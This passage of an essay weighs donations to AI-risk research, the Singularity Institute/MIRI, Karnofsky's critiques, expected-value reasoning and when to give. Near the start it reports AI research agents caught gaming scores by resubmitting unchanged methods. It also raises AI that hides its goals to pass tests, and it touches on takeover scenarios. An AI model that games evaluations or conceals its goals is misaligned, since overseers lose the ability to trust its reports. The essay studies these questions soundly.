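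The comparison was not quite fair, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A second test in the experiment is more relevant to Karnofsky's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and found that the human ideas made no difference to the results.

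But the agents relied heavily on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a variation on one known technique, in which the model learns from its own better answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%, though the researchers ran each version only once. People had also chosen the faults and built most of the tests. So the agents built on earlier human research, whereas Karnofsky had expected such tools to make it useless.

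The experiment, however, relied mostly on recent research on language models and did not use the Institute's theory of programs that rewrite their own code. This fits Karnofsky's narrower claim that theory written long before the technology would not help much, and it supports giving the Institute's theory a low chance of being relevant on the gradual path.

The agents could make progress only where a test showed whether they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a test yet, and that others may show up only after an AI has worked for days. An AI that successfully hid its goals would be an extreme case, since it would pass the tests. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

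Two other experiments come closer to the Institute's problem of controlling an AI more capable than its supervisor. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version Anthropic released after its full training closed 72%. But Sonnet was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

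Karnofsky was therefore largely right about faults that people can measure. But nobody has shown that AI can replace people in research on hidden goals, the danger that most worried the Institute.

### Comparing AI with other causes

A valuable donation can still be a poor choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. In 2010 Jonah Sinick, a critic who wrote several posts about the Institute on LessWrong, asked it to show that AI was the best existential risk to work on. He wanted it to compare numerical estimates of what work on AI and work on other risks would achieve. He had found no such analysis and concluded that the Institute's claim might be true but nobody could be confident of it.

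Supporters often argued that money would go further on AI because so few people worked on it. Sinick replied that people may neglect a problem because they know they can't do anything about it. Shulman, who worked at the Institute, answered that one has to look at why each risk gets the attention it does. Governments pay for research on epidemics because ordinary diseases kill people, and that research also gives some protection against a disease that could kill everyone. Fear of ordinary nuclear war and ordinary climate damage has similar side benefits. AI had no such smaller disaster to attract money, although military drones had begun to create some interest in machine ethics.

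This answers Sinick's suspicion well because it explains the neglect without assuming the problem is hopeless, but it does not provide the numbers he asked for.

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel showed that a donor has to consider the chance of solving each problem as well as the danger it poses. He supposed that unfriendly AI had a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and that some other risk had a 10% chance. If A is the probability of solving the AI problem and B the probability of solving the other one, the donor should compare 0.6A with 0.1B. The other risk is the better choice whenever B is more than six times A. If people had a 2% chance of working out Friendly AI and a 20% chance of removing the other risk, the comparison would be 0.012 against 0.02, and donating to reduce the smaller risk would be better.

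However, a donor needs to know how much one more gift changes the chance of solving the whole problem, and A and B measure only the chance itself. Suppose the world spends $1 million a year on AI risk and $1 billion on the other risk, and that each doubling of spending raises the chance of a solution by one percentage point for either risk. Another $1 million doubles the spending on AI risk but increases the spending on the other by only 0.1%. With Kruel's probabilities, the gift does about 4,000 times as much good if it goes to AI risk. Sinick objected that doubling the spending on AI risk might achieve nothing, in which case this advantage disappears.

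One LessWrong commenter changed his mind after doing his own calculation. He had ranked AI well below war and economic collapse as a risk, partly because he doubted that a takeoff would be hard. Two days later he put numbers on his doubts. He gave a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs would be hard, a 10% chance that it would happen without adequate safeguards, and a 10% chance that the AI would then go out of control. The product is 0.3%, which he called "completely unacceptable". He still thought the first takeoff was unlikely to be hard, but he had noticed that a small probability of a huge disaster is still a large expected loss.

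His figure measures only the danger. Another commenter tried to estimate the value of a gift. He assumed that AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. He concluded that $1 billion over the century would save a million expected lives, at $1,000 each, which he thought was about as good as the best ordinary charities. But his assumptions imply about 7 million lives, at roughly $140 each. Kruel objected that he could see no basis for the 1%. The commenter replied that without observable evidence, people have to start from their best guess, and that assuming zero is also a guess.

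### Whether a tiny chance is enough

Calculations like these can make almost any organisation look like a bargain. In the earlier example, a gift of $1,000 saved 6.3 expected lives, or one for every $160. If each $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, the Institute's annual budget of about $500,000 would lower it by only one in 200,000, even if its work was relevant. The cost per life looks low because the calculation multiplies this tiny reduction by 7 billion people.

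Some supporters were happy to accept that conclusion, but it rests on the Pascal's Mugging argument that Karnofsky and Murray had both rejected in 2011. Karnofsky noted in 2012 that Vassar and Yudkowsky had rejected it too.

Refusing to give on the basis of tiny chances does not rule out all work on AI risk. A 0.3% chance of disaster is not tiny by ordinary standards, and Tallinn's estimate was above 10%. The value of a gift depends on whether the whole project has a realistic chance of success, and Karnofsky doubted that the Institute's did. It matters little that one gift is unlikely to make the difference, because that is true of small gifts to any large project. Even if a $1 billion project were certain to succeed, a gift of $1,000 would provide only a millionth of the money.

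He also argued more generally, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), that donors who rely on explicit formulas for expected value often make the fundamental mistake of ignoring what they already knew, for instance that few gifts do an enormous amount of good. A Bayesian adjustment combines that earlier knowledge, called the prior, with the new estimate, and gives the estimate less weight the rougher it is.

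In the simplest version, the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, and the prior is centred on zero, so the donor starts by expecting a gift to achieve nothing. If the calculation gives a value of e, the adjusted value is

e · σp² / (σp² + σe²)

Here σp is the spread of the prior, or how much the value of gifts varies, and σe is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose σp is 1, so about two-thirds of gifts have a value between −1 and 1. If a gift to prevent extinction has a rough estimated value of 100 and a typical error of 100, its adjusted value is 100 × 1/(1 + 10,000), or about 0.01. A gift to a well-studied health charity with an estimated value of 1 and a typical error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 0.8, about 80 times as much.

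If the rough calculation had given 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000, the adjusted value would have been only 0.001. A mugger who promises more without better evidence therefore gets less. This is the attraction of the method, but the result depends heavily on the prior. With σp at 1, the donor treats a gift worth 100 as practically impossible before looking at any evidence. With σp at 10, the gift to prevent extinction and the health charity have almost equal adjusted values, 0.99 and about 1. Someone who believes that a few charities are hundreds of times better than the rest should discount the estimate much less.

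A donor has reason to distrust the highest estimate even without such a prior. Muehlhauser explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If ten charities are equally good and a donor's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the charity with the highest estimate will usually be overrated, on average by about one and a half times the typical error. Coverage Critic (2019), a blog, treats the posts by Karnofsky and Muehlhauser as two proposed solutions to this problem. It also points out that informal judgements have the same weakness, so a donor cannot avoid the problem by avoiding arithmetic.

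Tallinn was less willing to depart from the calculation. He told Karnofsky that only one way of dealing with uncertainty was mathematically correct. Karnofsky agreed about the mathematics but replied that their probabilities were not well defined. The discount is one way to allow for this, but it replaces a guess about the charity with a guess about charities in general.

### Whether the Institute could do the work

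Donors can usually learn something from a charity's results. If a clinic treats people who have a 10% chance of a heart attack within ten years and only 5% of them have one, the treatment probably works. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if the Institute cut the risk of an intelligence explosion from 1% to 0.8%, nobody could confirm it. Donors therefore had to judge the Institute by the quality of its people and their other achievements.

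Karnofsky told Murray in 2011 that he had seen little he would call impressive, such as patents, successful products or publications outside philosophy. He suggested that a team with rare insight into intelligence should be able to sell something harmless along the way, perhaps a program for translation or speech recognition. This would bring in money and test whether the insight was real. Murray and his colleagues answered that publishing widely useful knowledge about AGI might help somebody build a dangerous AGI. They added that Yudkowsky had begun a programming language, Flare, that might have impressed outsiders, but had dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem.

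Tallinn compared demanding commercial products to demanding that a cure for a fatal disease have some other use. A lifelong programmer, he vouched for the staff's intelligence. According to the Institute, he spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of its ideas and found no one. Support from Thiel, the Institute's other prominent backer, was weaker evidence. Karnofsky knew of no public statement in which Thiel endorsed the Institute's specific views, and Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default.

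In 2012 Karnofsky added that the staff seemed to think of themselves as unusually rational without having the achievements to show it. He warned that this could lead them to dismiss critics and hire people who already agreed with them. He also warned donors about survivorship bias, because people who imagine what a charity might achieve tend to think of famous organisations that succeeded and forget the many that failed.

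These doubts apply whatever path AI takes, so they lower the value of a gift even for a donor who fully accepts the Institute's account of that path. They also went out of date faster than the doubts about the path. Muehlhauser expected the Institute to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. A reader who had watched several Wikimedia groups grow thought the Institute's earlier disorder was normal for a young charity run by enthusiasts.

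### Possible harm

A donation could also increase existential risk. Karnofsky thought the Institute's work would most probably have no effect, but that if it had one, it would make extinction more likely. He believed that by preparing to build a Friendly agent, the Institute was encouraging people to build agents when tools would be safer.

Kruel worried about other kinds of harm. Researchers trying to make AGI safe might solve problems that made it easier to build, and the Institute might be unable to protect its findings from spies. He also feared that an almost Friendly AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, which could be worse than extinction. The Institute's answer to Karnofsky about publishing shows that it took the danger of leaks seriously, but secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to check the quality of its work.

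A fairly small chance of harm greatly reduces the expected value of a donation. Suppose a donor thinks that relevant work has a two-thirds chance of helping and a one-third chance of doing equal damage. The possible damage cancels half of the expected benefit, so the gift is worth a third of what it would be worth if the work were sure to help. The 3.7 expected lives per $1,000 that remained after the doubts about the path fall to 1.2, a larger proportional loss than the 42% those doubts caused.

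### Room for more funding

All these calculations assume that the Institute would use an extra gift to do extra work. In February 2011, Murray and his colleagues said they had no immediate plans for more money, though they were thinking of improving the space where people lived and worked, and they liked to have a small surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire. Vassar's panel of experts also needed funding, but it might not be part of the Institute.

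Karnofsky took this to mean that they were not yet asking GiveWell to send them new donors. He still wondered whether the Institute was, in stock-market terms, a "hold", which only existing donors should keep supporting, or a "sell", which they should stop supporting. If half of an extra $1,000 would have gone unspent, the 1.2 expected lives fall to 0.6, about a tenth of the original figure. Doubts about the path account for less of the fall from that original figure than doubts about harm do.

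In May 2012, Muehlhauser said the Institute now needed more money to recruit a research team and continue its reforms. But when a colleague claimed that the recent improvements would have been impossible without extra funding, he disagreed, writing that "money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things." Many of them had cost very little, and some came straight from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit.

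Karnofsky saw a stronger case for the Institute having some funding than for it having as much as it already had. He thought that withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating, because it would give the staff a reason to improve. He suggested that donors committed to reducing existential risk set the money aside for other organisations that might appear later.

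## Whether to give at once or wait

Setting money aside, as Karnofsky suggested, makes sense only if the money will do more good later. That depends partly on whether powerful AI arrives suddenly or gradually. Once a hard takeoff has begun, there is no time to raise money, hire people and do research, so donors have to pay for the preparation beforehand. If AI improves gradually, donors who wait can choose projects knowing what kind of system companies are building and which precautions are failing.

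Gradual progress helps a donor who waits only if it leaves enough time, after the first clear signs of danger, to finish the work the money would fund. Suppose a safety method takes five years to develop, and those signs appear two years before AI becomes too powerful to control. Two years is not a hard takeoff, but money held until the signs appeared would still come three years too late.

### The case for waiting

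In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky advised donors who were determined to reduce existential risk to use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account in which the donor gives up the money at once, the fund invests it, and the donor later recommends which charities should get it. Karnofsky pointed out that one person could set up a fund with "existential risk" in its name on behalf of many donors. He did not accept that people who cared about AI had to support the Institute just because nobody else was working on the problem.

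A year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had compared building safety tools so far in advance to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the difficulty of planning so far ahead "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She might then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

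Investment returns strengthen the case for waiting. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in twenty years. If better-targeted research also makes each dollar ten times as effective by then, the gift will do more than 26 times as much good as it would now, provided that AGI has not arrived and the problem still needs money.

### The case for giving early

Tallinn told Karnofsky in June 2011 that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades (by mid-2031). He believed its effects would be enormous and irreversible, so it was too risky to wait until people were better prepared to study it. He also did not think the good record of past technology justified waiting, and quoted Bostrom's remark that greater intelligence makes a dumb system safer but a smart one more dangerous.

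The 10% figure is a weaker argument for giving early than it seems, because a donor who saved for the whole twenty years would still have a 90% chance of being able to use the money. To justify giving early, a donor would also need a reason to think that early money does more good than later money.

Ord gave several such reasons. Early work can correct the direction of a field before people have built careers on a mistake. It can improve an organisation that will operate for decades. It can also attract more people, some of whom will recruit others, and he thought an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

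Some research also has to be done in sequence, because each step depends on the one before. Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. It supports starting a few years before AGI arrives, but not necessarily twenty.

After writing the essay, Ord added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on safety, so each extra piece of work will matter more. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. If it does, the world will have spent $10 million on safety by then, and if it comes later, $1 billion. Suppose also that doubling total spending halves the effect of an extra gift. The same gift then does 100 times as much good in the early case. If its value in the late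 case is 1, the two choices compare as follows:

- **Give now:** 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9
- **Invest for twenty years:** 0.9 × 2.65 = 2.4

Giving now is worth more than four times as much as waiting, almost entirely because of the unlikely early case. But if research done now is only a tenth as well aimed, the value of giving now falls to about 1.1 and waiting is better. In this example, the decision depends more on whether early research can address the right problem than on the exact probability of early AGI.

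Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing priorities, improving organisations and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. Ord's argument supports giving early to raise awareness. Karnofsky, by contrast, had advised donors in his 2012 essay to hold their money back, and Tallinn had wanted the Institute to build tools, which he ranked above raising awareness.

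### Why an unlikely hard takeoff might still come first

In August 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied this reasoning to the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know much more about the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. They also suggested that public concern might grow as large as concern about climate change, and that the world might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

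They concluded that safety researchers at the time should focus on fast takeoffs, even though they would prefer a slow one. Later researchers would have time to deal with a slow takeoff, but nobody else would be able to prepare for a fast one. If a fast takeoff has only a 5% chance, but early research does 100 times as much good there as in a slow one, then the fast takeoff accounts for about 84% of the research's expected value.

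A donor who doubts the Institute's path can therefore still have a reason to pay for work on it. But this calculation assumes that the work would help in a hard takeoff. Even the only researcher on a problem achieves little if the problem is hopeless or the theory fits the wrong kind of program. Karnofsky's doubts about relevance still apply on those points.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought people should try to make a slow takeoff more likely, and should not assume a fast one when choosing an overall strategy. They worried that publicity about the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage someone to build a system that used it. If so, the Institute's warnings could have helped to cause the fast takeoff it feared.

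### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the choice into a mathematical problem. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year. A simple version of their model has three parts:

1. **Money:** M′ = rM − x. The fund M earns a return r, and the funder spends x a year.
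2. **Research:** R′ = x^η. Spending adds to the stock of research R. Because η is below 1, doubling one year's spending less than doubles what it produces.
3. **Success:** if AGI arrives when the stock is R, the chance that it goes well is 1/(1 + e^(−l(R − R₀))). R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance, and l sets how sharply the chance rises around that point.

The funder looks for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. The full model also includes influence over AI developers, research that goes out of date, and a lower weight on success in the distant future.

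Much of the case for spending early rests on the value of η, which Cook and Corlouer set at 0.3 for research. At that value, spending $1 million a year for eight years produces 8 units of research, while saving the $8 million and spending it all in the last year produces only about 1.9.

The S-shaped chance of success can instead favor waiting. If the problem is so hard that a little research barely helps, it can be better to save until there is enough money to make a real difference. The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The dates are those by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Where Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the same case, the table shows the range.

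| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Depending on the case, the best plan did about 2% to 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year. So a funder who was slow to spend would usually have lost some of the money's value, but not most of it.

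These results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a six-month warning, during which the funder could spend 10% of the remaining money. This raised the value of the best plan by 36%. A one-year warning, with 20% of the money available to spend, raised it by 56%. Surprisingly, the warning also made it better to spend more in earlier years. The last-minute work may make success achievable, which would make the earlier research more valuable. If so, expecting a gradual takeoff is a reason to keep some money back, but not to put off most giving.

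The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes" on each, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was how poorly it handled research that other people would do anyway. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. A different model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best spending rate of no more than 5% a year even when AGI was likely to come soon.

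Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. But $17 billion of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI risk. Spending that was 3% of $4 billion would be about 5% of this smaller amount, which is the bottom of their recommended range. The collapse also showed that donors who wait can lose all the money they planned to give.

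### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky stopped waiting within a few years. He describes this in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then ran, which had grown out of GiveWell. In 2012 he had thought that more experts would endorse the Institute's arguments if they were good. Computer scientists' silence suggested to him that they had strong objections and were not bothering to explain them. His best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

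Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked in AI. Many of their colleagues turned out to be uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but had no specific argument against them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that there were no strong hidden objections.

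He also changed his view of the technology. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and neural networks were much harder to inspect than the software he had imagined. He still saw some potential in tools but now thought the approach was more likely to fail. During 2015 he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk. His public summary of his reasons does not include coming to expect a hard takeoff. He kept part of his old objection to untested plans, and still thought that many effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see what happens and adjust. But after studying the history of philanthropy, he was more hopeful about projects that had to rely mainly on reasoning.

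Karnofsky's account also shows a problem with waiting for better evidence, since evidence that makes a cause look better to one donor usually reaches other donors too. By 2015, Elon Musk had given $10 million to AI safety research, and Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had persuaded him had persuaded so many others that the field no longer needed his help.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. In 2012, $10,000 was about 2% of the Institute's annual spending. If a donor had invested it at 8.5%, the long-run return on American shares that Cook and Corlouer use, it would have grown to about $22,600 by 2022. By their estimate, annual spending on AI risk had by then reached up to $120 million, of which $22,600 is about 0.02%. If a gift's effect depends on its share of total spending, the later gift would have had to be about a hundred times as well targeted to do as much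 good. But nobody in 2012 could have known how fast spending would grow, and the comparison assumes that the Institute would have used the early gift. Even Tallinn had said in 2011 that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

### Grants to the renamed Institute

Open Philanthropy began supporting the Institute, by then called MIRI, in 2016 with a grant of $500,000, despite serious doubts about its research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, its reviewers agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had explained the problem of AI's goals early on, and partly because its research might improve. Karnofsky had therefore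 changed his mind about the danger, and somewhat about the organisation, but the reviewers did not share the Institute's confidence in its theory.

The grants soon became larger. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a further $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. For 2020, Open Philanthropy lists $7.7 million and Good Ventures $6.24 million, probably because another donor paid the rest. With the larger figure, the four grants total about $14.6 million, or 29 years of the Institute's spending at its 2011 level.

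MIRI later moved away from the kind of work the Institute had asked donors to support. In January 2024 it announced it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares was part of this effort. So even the people who had worked on the theory longest no longer expected it to prevent a catastrophe by itself. This does not prove the theory was useless, since a good theory could also come too late.

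### What the early money bought

The reviewers' opinion is the most direct evidence on the theory, and it is unfavourable. They expected the work to be of little use if AI developed through deep learning, as it since has. Their 20-year period runs until 2036, so the judgement is not final, but nothing in the design of today's AI agents depends on the Institute's theory of programs that rewrite their own code.

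Early donors seem to have got much more from the attention the Institute attracted. Tallinn said it was the first group to alert him to the problem, and he became one of its main donors. He also said Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, had told developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky learned about AI risk in 2007 from people in the community around the Institute, including Vassar and Shulman. By Cook and Corlouer's count, the organisation he later ran had given $243.5 million to reduce the risk by October 2022.

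These accounts are good evidence of who introduced whom to the idea, but much weaker evidence of how much difference the Institute made, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Karnofsky heard the argument in 2007 but was not persuaded until about 2015, and he gives much of the credit to the reception of Bostrom's book. If Bostrom would have written it without the Institute, Karnofsky might have changed his mind at about the same time. But Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff, which suggests that few others were ready to make the case.

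Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk averaged about $34 million a year from 2015 to 2022. If the Institute's early work led Open Philanthropy to start even one year sooner, that work brought in roughly an extra year of grants, many times what the Institute spent in a year. The work deserves no credit for the grants if it made no difference to the date. Nobody can settle which is closer to the truth, because we can't observe what would have happened without the Institute's work.

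It is also hard to separate the effects of drawing attention to AI risk from the effects of theoretical work. Ord thought that a movement with only abstract warnings would struggle to survive, and that some early research was needed to attract academics. The Institute's papers may therefore have helped recruit people even if nobody used their results. Attention may have done harm as well as good. Cook and Corlouer noted that heavy spending on AI risk could draw investment into making AI more powerful.

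### Giving in 2026

Karnofsky's advice to wait applied to a field with very few organisations. In 2011 Tallinn knew of between two and five research groups that took safety seriously, including the Institute. Donors now have many more to choose from. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to an editor's note on his *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for technical safety research and planned to award about $40 million in five months, 80 times the Institute's yearly spending in 2011.

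The field now has more money, so a typical gift makes up a smaller share of it, but donors have much better evidence for choosing where to give. Researchers can now test safety methods on the kinds of systems that companies sell, which makes Ord's problem of nearsightedness less severe. Investments also have less time to grow before AGI might arrive.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord forecast when AI would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He put the chance within five years at about one in five. Those five years end within months of the end of Tallinn's two-decade window, so Ord gives the rest of that window about twice the minimum probability that Tallinn gave to all twenty years.

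Ord thinks governments and academics should do much more to prepare for AI that arrives early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be preparing for little else, and that they undervalue projects that take five years or more. In his example, a book takes about five years to have much effect, so if there is a one-in-five chance that powerful AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its value. He also points to AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, which was unfamiliar when he first heard about it ten years earlier and now has hundreds of practitioners.

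Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise questions the habit of concentrating on early AGI. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and the risk of an AI takeover may be higher. But if it comes later, people have more time to gather resources and understand what they are dealing with, so a given effort might achieve more.

Neither argument is a reason to leave money in a fund until the danger is obvious. A research field that needs ten years to grow has to start ten years before anyone needs it, so a donor who expects AI to arrive slowly may still have to support the field now. Ord adds that safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, and that for some direct work this neglect matters more than the risk of finishing too late.
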